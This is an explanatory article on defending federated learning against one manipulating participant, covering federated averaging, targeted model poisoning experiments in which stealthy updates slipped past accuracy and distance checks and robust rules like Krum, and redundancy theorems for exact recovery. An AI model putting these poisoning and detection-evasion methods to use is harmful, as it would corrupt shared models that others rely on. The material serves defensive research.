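# Protecting Collaborative and Federated Learning Against One Manipulating Participant

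## How participants train a shared model, and what one of them can do to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people, companies or devices that hold them. A central server sends out a model, each participant improves it a little on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list three systems that work this way: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Collaborative learning is a broader term that also covers groups whose members exchange results directly, without a server.

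Because participants keep their data at home, nobody can check their work. Each participant sends the server a list of numbers. The server can't see where they came from, but they go into a model that everyone uses. A participant may send the wrong numbers because it is broken, hostile or acting in its own interest. What the server can do about it depends mostly on whether another participant has data about the same thing, because otherwise there is little to compare the numbers with.

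### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current model w, which is a long vector of numbers.
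2. Each participant splits its own data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the model a small step the opposite way. It goes through its data a fixed number of times.
3. Each participant sends back the model it ends up with. Sending the difference from the old model comes to the same thing, and that difference is the participant's update, Δ.
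4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model.

If participant i holds mᵢ examples, and all the participants together hold m, the new model is

w_new = w + Σ (mᵢ/m) Δᵢ

so a participant with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. When every participant takes part and makes only a single step, on all of its data at once, this average is exactly the step that ordinary training on the pooled data would take. With more local steps the match is no longer exact, but the participants need to communicate far less often: McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

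Whether averaging neural networks produces a useful model can depend on their starting settings. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random settings, but when they started from the same settings, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging gives every participant the same starting point in each round. This also helps anyone who wants to check the updates, because changes from the same point can be meaningfully compared.

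The server receives only a vector and a count of examples from each participant, with no data, labels or record of the training. Each participant reports its own count, and can gain weight in the average by overstating it.

Protecting privacy can make updates even harder to check. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't require the senders' identities, so participants could send their updates through an anonymising network, and that the server has no reason to keep an update after using it. Both measures help privacy, but they also remove the information a check would need to link a suspicious update to its sender and compare it with earlier ones. Their paper mentions participants that send corrupted updates but leaves them out of its scope.

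The server could try to check a participant's work by having others repeat it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers this for ordinary distributed training, where privacy is no obstacle. Every machine would need the same data and would have to repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Private data make the problem worse, because a second participant can't repeat the work without seeing the data.

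### One participant among ten

In a simple example, ten participants with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Nine are honest, and their updates are all close to 1 and add up to 9. If the tenth is also honest and sends 1, the average is 1.

Now suppose the tenth participant wants the average to be 5. It sends 41, because (9 + 41)/10 = 5. If it wants −10, it sends −109. For any target u, it sends 10u − 9, and the server moves the model by u. Real models have millions of parameters or more, but the same arithmetic works for each one separately, so one participant can choose the whole vector. Adding participants doesn't prevent this. With a thousand of them, the manipulating one has to send a larger number, but the averaging rule doesn't limit how large that number can be.

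Blanchard and colleagues proved the general version. If the server combines the n vectors by any linear rule, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with fixed nonzero weights, a single participant can make F equal to any vector U. Participant n sends (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ, and everything except U cancels. Choosing different nonzero weights therefore doesn't prevent the manipulation. Giving the manipulating participant a weight of zero would, but the server would have to know who it is. Researchers call such a participant *Byzantine*, meaning that its behaviour may be completely arbitrary.

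The proof assumes that the manipulating participant knows what the others are about to send, but a close guess still brings the average near its target. If the tenth participant above guesses that the others' updates will add up to 9.5 when they actually add up to 9, it sends 40.5. Averaging divides its error of 0.5 by ten, so the result is 4.95 instead of 5.

The theorem does not show that the manipulation would go unnoticed. An update of 41 among updates near 1 is easy to spot, but plain averaging doesn't include a check for such outliers. Most of the subject concerns how a server should check updates and what a participant can still do by staying close enough to the others to pass.

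### Faults, sabotage and self-interest

Participants deviate for different reasons, and some deviations are unintentional faults. Blanchard and colleagues mention crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are distributed across the machines. A fault can make a participant's vector as wrong as an attacker's.

Sabotage, or deliberate damage, can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted saboteur wants the model to be worse at everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this can go on for a long time, because a provider whose model reaches 78 to 82 percent accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85 percent. They suggest that a company might do this to quietly degrade a competitor's service. A targeted saboteur wants the model to make errors on particular inputs but work normally on all others, so that nobody looks for a problem.

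A self-interested participant wants to get more out of the arrangement than it puts in, not to harm the model. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) describes free-riding, where a participant does no work, uploads something like random updates and still receives the finished model. Another participant might exaggerate an honest update so that the shared model fits that participant's data better.

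These motives usually can't be inferred from the numbers a participant submits. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure look the same to a detector. An honest participant with unusual data can look much like either, and unusual data are normal in federated learning because, for example, each phone reflects one person's habits. The motive still matters when choosing a response, since a fine might change a free-rider's behavior but won't fix a faulty machine, which needs repair.

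### The 2018 experiments with a single malicious participant

Blanchard and colleagues showed that one participant can move an average to any value. Their result leaves open whether a lone participant that sees only the shared model and its own data could do something subtler than wreck the training. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, using exactly one malicious participant. That participant tried to make the shared model give one example, chosen in advance, a chosen wrong label while otherwise working normally.

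Bhagoji and colleagues ran the experiment with 10 participants, all active in every round, and with 100, of whom a random tenth took part in each round. One dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small grey training images of clothing and shoes in ten classes. The malicious participant wanted the model to classify a particular sandal as a sneaker. The other was Adult Census, with more than 40,000 records from the 1994 US census, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew all the participants' data from the same distribution to make the attack harder, since a deviating update stands out more when the honest ones resemble each other.

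The attack worked quickly. With ten participants, the shared model put the sandal in the wrong class with 93 percent confidence by the third round and 99 percent by the fourth, and its final accuracy on ordinary test images was still good. On the census data, the attack lowered accuracy from 84.8 percent to about 80 percent. A stealthier version kept accuracy at 84 percent, and the model gave the wrong answer with about 70 percent confidence. With 100 participants, the planted error appeared and disappeared during training because many rounds included only honest participants, but it was present at the end.

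Bhagoji and colleagues also considered whether a server could have detected the attacker using two checks. The first tests whether an update on its own gives a model with much lower accuracy on held-out data than the other participants' updates do. The second tests whether the update is unusually far from the rest. Both checks could detect the plain version of the attack. With a tolerance of ten percentage points on accuracy, an intermediate version passed the first check in 10 of 15 rounds, and the stealthiest version passed both checks in almost all rounds.

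Bhagoji and colleagues then replaced the average with two rules that other researchers had designed to withstand arbitrary participants. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, picked the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under a coordinate-by-coordinate median, the model made the planted error with a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. These results are consistent with the theorems behind the rules, which guarantee that training converges to a good model, because a model that misclassifies one sandal can still be good by that measure. They add that the theorems' conditions generally don't hold for neural networks. In a further run, Krum chose the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds and accuracy collapsed.

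The danger came from the participant's control over the update it sent. When the participant only mislabelled its own data and otherwise followed the protocol, even 1,000 copies of the wrongly labelled sandal had no effect on the shared model's answer.

### What later work found

These were small experiments, mostly with one target image and ten participants, and later results are mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Averaged over the defences, the stealthiest of the 2018 attacks succeeded 43.0 percent of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 5.1 percent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Zhang and colleagues think attacks of this kind do poorly because the attacker has to retune many settings for each dataset. The 2018 results therefore show what was possible in a particular set-up, but they are not a reliable guide to success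 rates elsewhere.

The more basic objection comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who dispute that one compromised participant is enough to stop a plain average from converging in practice. Real systems on phones have thousands to billions of participants and pick a small fraction per round. For such systems they consider it realistic that an attacker corrupts the data of at most 0.1 percent of participants, or takes full control of the updates of at most 0.01 percent, which is one participant in ten thousand. With a plain average and no defence, they measured these accuracies:

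| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of participants with corrupted data | 0.01% of participants with manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Losing ten points of accuracy on FEMNIST to one participant in ten thousand is serious by the paper's own standard, which treats a fall from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 as significant for a production system. The paper still calls this highly robust, and the result is certainly far from a model that never converges. It also reports that defences that need little computation remove most of the damage. A simple cap on the size of each update protected the model about as well as much more elaborate rules.

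Much of the explanation for how this fits with the proof that one participant can send the average anywhere is probably that the proof is about a round in which the manipulating participant takes part. In a very large system that participant rarely does, and the honest participants have many rounds in between to pull the model back.

It doesn't help a group of ten hospitals or banks, where everyone takes part in every round. For groups like these, of up to about a hundred organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found corrupted data harmless even under the plain average. They also argue that manipulated updates are unlikely to be a major risk, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This second argument concerns only how likely an attack is, and doesn't show that the average would withstand one. The paper also lists "competing banks" as an example of participants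 that don't trust each other.

The question still matters for large systems. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports that many compromised participants can degrade models protected by eight current defences, even without communicating with each other.

### What a defence can aim for

A defence can try to *detect* deviation. The server establishes that some participant isn't following the protocol and, ideally, which one, and then it can exclude that participant or investigate. The detection threshold is hard to set, because a loose one misses a careful manipulator, while a tight one excludes honest participants with unusual data, who may have the most to contribute.

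The server can instead try to *neutralise* the effect of manipulation without naming anyone, by combining the updates with a rule that limits how far any single update can move the result. Medians and trimmed averages are examples. Such rules have to be non-linear, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. This approach avoids false accusations, but it also reduces the influence of honest participants whose updates are unusual, and it leaves the manipulator in place for the next round.

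It can also try to *remove the incentive* by arranging payments or access so that a participant does best by reporting honestly. This addresses the free-rider and the exaggerator, but it does nothing about a broken machine and little about a saboteur who gains more from the damage than the scheme can take away.

A server can pursue these aims together, for example by capping every update and still investigating the unusual ones. But success means something different for each aim, and only neutralising has a standard mathematical definition.

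### The best model for the honest participants

Each participant i has a cost function, Qᵢ(x), which measures how badly the model x does on that participant's data. When all participants are honest, the goal is to find the x that minimizes Q₁(x) + … + Qₙ(x).

Once a participant deviates, this goal no longer makes sense. The sum includes a term for that participant's true data, and the honest parties may never learn anything about that term, as Liu (2021) explains in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*. For example, if a hospital sends fabricated updates, the server can't reconstruct the hospital's real patient records from them, however good those records are. The remaining goal is to find the best model for the honest participants, which is the x that minimises the sum of their costs.

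Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) define this formally in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. With one possible manipulator among n participants, an algorithm is (1, ε)-resilient if, for every set of n − 1 honest participants, its output lies within distance ε of a model that minimizes their summed costs, whatever the remaining participant sends. A smaller ε is a stronger guarantee, and ε = 0 means the manipulator has no effect. They measure the distance between models rather than the difference in cost, because multiplying every cost by ten would multiply that difference by ten without changing the best model.

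Disagreement between honest participants limits the accuracy any defence can guarantee, because the definition covers every set of n − 1 honest participants. If one participant deviates, there is only one such set, and the output has to be close to its best model. If nobody deviates, the output has to be close to the best model of every group that leaves one participant out. The server can't tell which case it is in. Suppose three honest participants have their best values at 0, 1 and 2, and each one's loss is the squared distance from its value. The best values for the three possible pairs are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A single output can't be closer than 0.5 to all of them, so ε is at least 0.5 even when nobody cheats.

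In general, therefore, the server can't guarantee that it will find the honest optimum exactly. Liu reports a result by Su and Vaidya that, for convex cost functions with a single parameter, the server can guarantee only the best model for some weighted mix of the honest participants. It can guarantee a meaningful share of the weight to all but f of them, where f is the number of possible manipulators. With nine honest participants and one manipulator, at least eight of the nine get such a share. Exact recovery is possible only if the data are redundant, so that leaving participants out doesn't change the best model.

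The definition also doesn't guarantee that individual predictions stay the same. Resilience limits how far a manipulator can move the model, but as the sandal example shows, a model within a small ε of the honest optimum can still give the wrong answer on one chosen input.

### Why two participants are never enough

Liu and colleagues prove, with almost no mathematics, that when one of two participants may be manipulating, no deterministic algorithm is resilient for any ε, however large.

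Suppose somebody believes an algorithm is (1, ε)-resilient. Participant 1 is honest, and its cost is lowest at x₁. Participant 2 makes up a cost function by shifting a copy of participant 1's until its lowest point, x₂, is more than 2ε from x₁. Participant 2 then behaves exactly as an honest participant with that cost would.

The server now has two equally plausible reports. The output must lie within ε of x₁ if participant 1 is honest, and within ε of x₂ if participant 2 is. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a deterministic algorithm gives the same output in both. But no point is within ε of both x₁ and x₂. With ε = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, for example, the output would have to lie between −1 and 1 and also between 2 and 4. Choosing between the reports by coin toss would be right only half the time.

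The same holds whenever half or more of the participants may deviate, so for one manipulator the minimum is three participants. More computing power or more data from the same two participants wouldn't help, because both reports are internally consistent and the server can't tell from them which is made up. The server needs a third source, either another participant or some data of its own, with evidence on the point where the first two disagree. If two hospitals report opposite effects of a drug, a third hospital that has never prescribed it can't help the server tell which report is false.

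## When the other participants' data are enough

Three companies store food in the same cold room, and each has an accurate thermometer there. Suppose at most one of them lies about the temperature. If only one company reports it, nobody can check the report, since any number could be true. If two companies report 4 and 9 degrees, one of them is lying, but nobody can tell which. If all three report, and their numbers are 4, 9 and 4, the temperature is 4, because at least one of the two that agree is honest.

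Engineers use the same count to protect messages against transmission errors. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) point out in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that a code can correct t wrong symbols exactly when any two of its valid messages differ in at least 2t + 1 places, which is three places for a single error.

In collaborative learning, two participants rarely measure exactly the same number, because each has data about a different mixture of the model's parameters. The count of three still applies, but to each direction in which the model could change rather than to a single number.

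### Three participants for every direction

Suppose a model has two parameters, x₁ and x₂, whose true values are 2 and 3, and each participant's data determine one combination of them:

| Participant | Combination its data determine | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 2 |
| B | x₂ | 3 |
| C | x₁ + x₂ | 5 |
| D | x₁ − x₂ | −1 |

If only A and B take part, either can lie without being detected, because every pair of reports fits some model. Adding C makes a check possible, since the reports of A and B should add up to C's. If C sends 7 instead of 5, the server can detect that something is wrong, but not who caused it. The model (2, 3) fits if C is lying, (2, 5) fits if B is, and (4, 3) fits if A is. Once D reports −1 as well, only (2, 3) agrees with three of the four reports, so the server can recover the right model and identify C's report as false. This works even though no two participants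 measured the same thing, because their data only need to overlap in what they imply about the model.

In general, the server can stack the combinations into a matrix Φ, with one row or block of rows per participant. The reports are then z = Φx + e, where e is zero except in the manipulating participant's rows. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, proved that the server can detect every false report from one participant if and only if Φ keeps full column rank whichever participant's rows are removed, which means that the remaining rows determine x uniquely.

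If the other participants' rows don't determine the true model x, some nonzero change d to the model leaves all their reports unchanged. The manipulating participant can then report as if the true model were x + d, and everything the server receives will fit x + d. If the other participants' rows do determine x, their reports fit only x, so a false report from the manipulating participant contradicts them.

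To correct a false report, the server needs data whose rank stays the same when any two participants are removed. Suppose only B and C have data about a direction d. If B reports according to x and C according to x + d, then either the model is x and C is lying, or the model is x + d and B is lying. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it can't tell who is lying. This can't happen if, for each direction, at least three participants have data about it. Two different models would then predict different reports for at least three participants. But if each model contradicts at most one participant's report, their predictions can differ for at most two participants, so the models must be the same.

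In the linear case without noise, data coverage can therefore be defined exactly as the number of participants with data on each direction. If only one participant covers a direction, the server can't check what it reports there. With two, the server can detect a manipulated report, and with three it can correct it. The count has to hold for every direction, including combinations of parameters, because a manipulator can exploit a single badly covered combination even if several participants have data on each parameter.

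A standard test for contradictions fits the model to all the reports by least squares and checks the residuals, the differences between the reports and the fit. When C sends 7 and D is absent, the best fit is about (2.67, 3.67), and all three reports differ from it by 0.67. The server can therefore detect the lie, but it can't tell who lied because the residuals are equal in size.

Noise makes the test less sensitive. Lee and colleagues show that if each honest report can be off by at most v, a residual above √p · v proves manipulation, where p is the number of participants. With three participants and v = 0.1, the threshold is 0.173. If the honest reports happen to be exact, a lie of 0.5 by C leaves residuals of 0.167, so the test misses it even though the lie is five times the largest possible honest error.

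A lie that passes the check can do only limited damage. When no residual exceeds the threshold, the estimate is within (√p + 1)√(p − 1) · v/ρ of the true model, where ρ is the smallest singular value Φ can have after any one participant is removed. It measures how firmly the others' data determine the model in the direction they cover least. For A, B and C the bound is about 0.63. The bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, so a manipulator can distort the model almost as much in a direction the others barely cover as in one they don't cover at all.

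### Redundancy in the participants' costs

In training, each participant has a cost function instead of one of these equations. If participant i's cost is the squared error (zᵢ − aᵢ·x)², the models that minimise it are the ones that fit the participant's report perfectly, and in the example above they form a line. For more complicated models there may be no report to fit, but each participant still has a set of models that minimise its cost.

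Gupta and Vaidya use these sets to define *2f-redundancy*. With one possible manipulator (f = 1), the property requires that some model minimise every participant's true cost at once. It also requires that, for any n − 2 participants, the models that are best for all of them are exactly the models that are best for everybody.

Liu and Vaidya (2024), in *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to work with. It requires that some model be best for everyone, and that every model that isn't best for everyone be suboptimal for at least 2f + 1 participants. With one manipulator (f = 1), that means at least three participants, as with the thermometers.

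This form shows why redundancy is sufficient. Suppose every participant objects to each model that doesn't minimise its loss. Only the manipulator can object to a correct model, so a correct model gets at most one objection. At least three participants have reason to object to a wrong model, and at most one of them is the manipulator, so at least two honest objections remain. A server that rejects every model with two or more objections therefore keeps exactly the models that are best for all the honest participants, without having to identify the manipulator.

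### Why exact recovery is impossible without redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya proved that an algorithm can find the honest participants' best model exactly, despite up to f manipulators, if and only if the costs have 2f-redundancy. They assume that the manipulators are a minority, that every group of participants has a finite best model, and that the server receives the complete cost function each participant reports. They also assume that the costs are differentiable and convex (bowl-shaped), so any point where the slope is zero is a minimum.

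The proof of necessity uses pairs of situations that look the same to the server. It goes as follows for one manipulator.

Suppose some algorithm always finds the honest best model, the one that minimises the total cost of the honest participants. In one situation, everybody is honest. In another, participant i misreports its cost by sending the same cost function as in the first. The server receives identical messages in both, so the algorithm outputs the same model x. In the first situation, x must minimise the total of all the reported costs, so the gradient of that total is zero at x. In the second, x must minimise the total of the others' costs, so that gradient is zero at x too. The difference between these gradients is the gradient of participant i's reported cost, so it is also zero at x, and because the reported cost is convex, x minimises it. The same argument works for every participant,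 so exact recovery requires one model that is best for all of them.

Now suppose that such a model exists but some group of n − 2 participants doesn't pin it down. Then there is a model y that is best for everyone in the group but not for one of the two remaining participants. Call that participant B and the other one C. Again there are two possibilities:

- B is honest and C is lying. C reports a cost function whose only minimum is at y.
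- C is honest and really has that cost function. B is lying, and reports the same cost function as before.

The algorithm receives identical messages in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The right answer must be best for every honest participant. If C is honest, y is the only such model, so the algorithm must output y. If B is honest, y is wrong because it isn't best for B, so no algorithm can get both cases right.

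The reports 2, 3 and 7 from the earlier example are a case of this. A's report alone doesn't determine the model, since it contains no information about x₂. C's report of 7 makes (2, 5) look right, and the server can't rule out that B invented its 3.

### When the data are only nearly redundant

Real data never agree perfectly, so Liu and colleagues, who defined resilience within a distance ε, also defined an approximate form of redundancy. For one manipulator, the definition compares the best model for any n − 1 participants with the best model for the n − 2 that remain after leaving out one more. If the two models are at most ε apart for every choice of participants, the costs have *(2, ε)-redundancy*. When a group has several equally good best models, the definition uses the largest distance from any model in either group's set to the nearest model in the other set. Setting ε = 0 gives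 exact redundancy.

Two theorems connect this property to what a defence can guarantee. A deterministic algorithm can be resilient within ε only if the costs have (2, ε)-redundancy. If they do, an algorithm can achieve resilience within 2ε.

Liu and colleagues prove the first theorem using a model with one parameter, so every best model is a point on a line. If (2, ε)-redundancy fails, there is a group S of n − 1 participants whose best model moves by more than ε when one member leaves. Let T be the smaller group, and let ε + δ be the distance between the two best models, where δ > 0. The manipulator is the one participant outside S. It invents a cost function so that the best model for T's costs plus its own lies ε + δ from T's best model, on the opposite side from S's.

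Either S, or T together with the manipulator, could now be the group of n − 1 honest participants. The two groups' best models are 2ε + 2δ apart, so no output lies within ε of both, and the proof ends as it did for two participants.

The three participants from the previous section, with best values at 0, 1 and 2 and squared distances as costs, illustrate this. The best value for the participants at 0 and 2 is 1. Leaving out either of them moves it by 1, so ε is 1 for this group. If the participant at 1 is the manipulator and reports a best value of 4, the server receives 0, 2 and 4. The right answer is 1 if the honest pair is 0 and 2, and 3 if it is 2 and 4. The server's best output is 2, which is 1 away from either answer. Disagreement between these participants already made an error of 0.5 unavoidable when nobody cheated, and allowing for a manipulator doubles it to 1.

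The second theorem's bound is 2ε rather than ε because its proof bounds the distance from the algorithm's output to the honest best model in two steps, through a group of n − 2 honest participants, and each step can add ε. So if ε is the smallest value for which redundancy holds, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, but there is an algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 2ε. That algorithm has to solve a training problem for each of a very large number of groups, and Liu and colleagues don't consider it practical.

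### The same condition for sensors

Control engineers had already arrived at this condition while studying how to determine a machine's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, when an attacker controls some of its sensors. A system is *observable* if its sensor readings over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) defines a system as s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) reports that, without noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite k attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. For one attacked sensor, this means that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any two are removed.

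As with manipulating participants, recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half of the sensors, because the condition would then have to hold with every sensor removed.

For sensors whose readings depend linearly on the state, Liu and colleagues note that 2f-sparse observability and 2f-redundancy are equivalent. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the sensor result to one class of nonlinear systems. Gupta and Vaidya's theorem is more general because it covers nonlinear observations and costs unrelated to sensors.

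In sensor systems, redundancy can come from repeated readings as well as from extra instruments. A series of readings of a vehicle's position also reveals its speed, so one position sensor can determine both. Three position sensors are then enough to correct for one that gives false readings, without a speedometer.

Engineers also know in advance which quantities each sensor measures, so they can check the condition before anything goes wrong, although they must test every possible removal. With 100 sensors and one attacker, that means testing 4,950 pairs. A federated server can't check in advance this way because it doesn't know what data each participant holds, and the manipulator can lie about its own data.

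### How much depends on the assumptions

Giving the server complete cost functions strengthens the impossibility result, because if the server can't find the honest best model with all that information, it can't do so with less. It also weakens the positive result, because in practice the server only gets updates computed at a few models, and a full description of a participant's cost function can reveal a great deal about its private data.

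Redundancy can still be enough when participants take their own training steps between rounds, provided further conditions hold. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) shows that, with 2f-redundancy and exact gradients rather than gradients from random batches, the algorithm finds the exact solution for the honest participants' data despite up to f manipulators. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per round, as it would without manipulators.

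Gupta and Vaidya use convexity only to prove that redundancy is necessary. Convexity lets them conclude that a model with zero gradient is a minimum, which is false for neural networks. Their proof that redundancy is sufficient needs neither convexity nor differentiability, so if a neural network's costs did have exact redundancy, a server with unlimited computing power could recover the best model for the honest participants. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues doesn't need differentiable costs either.

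Both impossibility proofs also need the manipulator's invented cost function to be believable. In the single-parameter proof, the manipulator must be able to report any best value. If the server knew that no honest participant could have a best value above 3, it could tell that the participant that reported 4 was lying. Such outside knowledge can substitute for a missing participant, as long as it concerns the direction in which the manipulator is lying.

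Without redundancy, a weaker guarantee is still possible. Gupta and Vaidya show that when costs are never negative and there is one manipulator, the server can find a model whose total cost to the honest participants, after leaving out at most one of them, is no higher than the lowest total cost achievable for all of them together. They call this *weak resilience*. In the earlier example with reports 0, 2 and 4, if the participants at 0 and 2 are honest, their lowest possible total cost is 2. An output of 3 satisfies the guarantee because the participant at 2 then has a cost of only 1, and the other honest participant's cost of 9 can be left out.

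### Where redundancy comes from, and what noise does to it

The simplest case of redundancy is when all participants draw their data from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues define a participant's cost as its expected loss, the average error over the whole distribution that its data come from. Participants who share a distribution therefore have the same cost function and the same best models, so any one of them could stand in for the rest.

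However, participants train on finite samples, and two samples from the same distribution give slightly different best models. Suppose ten participants each estimate an average from 100 examples, where individual examples have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is typically off by about 0.1. Removing one participant from a group of nine moves the group's average by an eighth of the distance between that participant's estimate and the average, typically a little over 0.01. The value of ε depends on the worst case, so it will be somewhat larger. More examples or more participants make it smaller, but with random samples it practically never reaches zero, the value exact recovery requires.

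One unusual honest participant has a much larger effect. Suppose nine of the ten participants have a best value of 1 and the tenth, also honest, has a best value of 5. The best value for a group of eight of the nine plus the tenth is about 1.44. Without the tenth, it is 1. So ε is at least 0.44 even though nine participants agree perfectly, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

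Researchers disagree about how common redundancy is. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020) wrote that it occurs naturally in many applications, including sensing and learning from homogeneous data. A year later, Liu and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, wrote that identical distributions are rare in practice and called exact fault-tolerance in realistic learning "extremely difficult (if not impossible)". The later view seems more accurate for federated learning, which usually brings participants together because they differ.

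Participants' data can differ and still be redundant, though. Participants A, B, C and D all had different data, but one model fitted all of them. Redundancy requires that the same rule hold everywhere and that enough participants have data on each part of it. Hospitals with different mixes of patients can meet this requirement if a disease looks the same at every hospital.

Large neural networks may satisfy only half of the definition. A network with enough parameters can often fit everybody's training data, so a model that is best for everyone exists. But suppose only one hospital has ever treated a certain rare disease. A model that gets this disease wrong and everything else right is also best for every other hospital. Only that one hospital has reason to object to the model, while redundancy requires three participants with reason to object. If the hospital sends false updates about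 the disease, the others have no data to contradict it. If it is honest, a server that requires two objections will ignore its objection.

### Networks without a server

The results so far rely on a server that everyone trusts. When participants exchange messages directly, a manipulator can also tell different participants different things. Liu and colleagues point out that participants can simulate a trusted server if each can reach every other directly and fewer than a third of them manipulate. They use a Byzantine broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest participants end up with the same version of every message. With one manipulator, this raises the minimum number of participants from three to four.

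Gupta and colleagues designed a simpler method for such complete networks. Each participant keeps its own estimate of the model, ignores the f estimates farthest from it, and moves towards the rest. With 2f-redundancy it recovers the honest best model exactly, provided that

f/(n − f) < (1 − √(1 + λ/μ))²

Here μ limits how quickly the gradients of the honest costs can change, and λ measures how sharply the average honest cost curves upwards around its minimum. The ratio λ/μ can't exceed 1, so even in the best case the method needs at least seven participants to tolerate one manipulator. With a ratio of 0.5, it needs at least 21. Other methods may need fewer.

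In many networks, participants can reach only some of the others directly. Liu and Vaidya show that with 2f-redundancy and at least 2f + 2 participants, the honest ones can find the models that are best for all of them if and only if the network is (2f + 1)-connected. For one manipulator, this means that the remaining participants can still communicate after any two are removed. A participant can then send a message to a distant one along three routes that share no intermediate participant. The manipulator can corrupt at most one route, so the receiver accepts the version that arrives at least twice.

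Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization*, use an iterative method that doesn't send complete cost functions around the network. They require redundancy among all participants, not only the honest ones, because a network's designer can't know in advance who will be honest. The method is hard to use for machine learning, and Zhu and colleagues say it isn't practical in high dimensions. If each participant has at most one manipulator among its neighbours, every participant needs at least d + 2 neighbours, where d is the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need more than a million neighbours per participant. The method also assumes that the set of best models has some volume, which excludes problems with a single best model.

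Slow participants make the requirement stricter. If messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a silent manipulator from an honest participant with a bad connection, so the others must be able to continue without waiting for everyone. Liu and Vaidya state that this raises the requirement from 2f-redundancy to 3f-redundancy. With one manipulator, at least four participants must then have reason to object to every wrong model. *Impact of Redundancy on Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2022) covers both problems with a single redundancy condition that allows for up to f manipulators and r slow participants. Its guarantee improves as redundancy increases.

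Recent work still relies on redundancy. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) doesn't require the honest participants to know who the attackers are, but it assumes redundant costs. This redundancy ensures that the best models for the honest participants are also the best models for everyone's true costs, including the attackers'.

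With redundant costs, the honest participants can recover the exact answer without identifying anyone, as Gupta and Vaidya proved. Exact recovery is impossible when that redundancy is missing. *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) guarantees only that honest participants end up within some distance of the right model, and attributes this to the impossibility of accurately detecting and isolating manipulators without prior knowledge. That explanation is too broad, because exact recovery doesn't always require detection. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts the problem more precisely: a server can't distinguish manipulators from honest participants with outlying costs, so any bounded guarantee has to assume some similarity between the honest ones.

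## Limiting one participant's effect without naming it

The algorithm that guarantees resilience within 2ε is too slow for practical use. The usual faster alternative is to replace the average in each round with a robust aggregation rule, whose output stays nearly the same whatever the manipulator sends.

Suppose five participants train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the updates A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2), C = (2, 3) and D = (3, 5). The goal is to recover their average, (2, 3). The fifth participant, E, is the manipulator. In one case it sends (12, −7), which is far from the honest updates. In the other it sends (−2, −3), which is the honest average negated and has the same length as C's update. A plain average of all five updates gives (4, 1) in the first case and (1.2, 1.8) in the second.

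### Sorting one parameter at a time

To compute the *coordinate-wise median*, the server sorts the five values for each parameter and takes the middle one. When E sends (12, −7), the values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, and those for the second are −7, 2, 2, 3 and 5, so the median is (2, 2). The *trimmed mean* drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, which gives (2.33, 2.33). E could send 12 million instead of 12 without changing either result.

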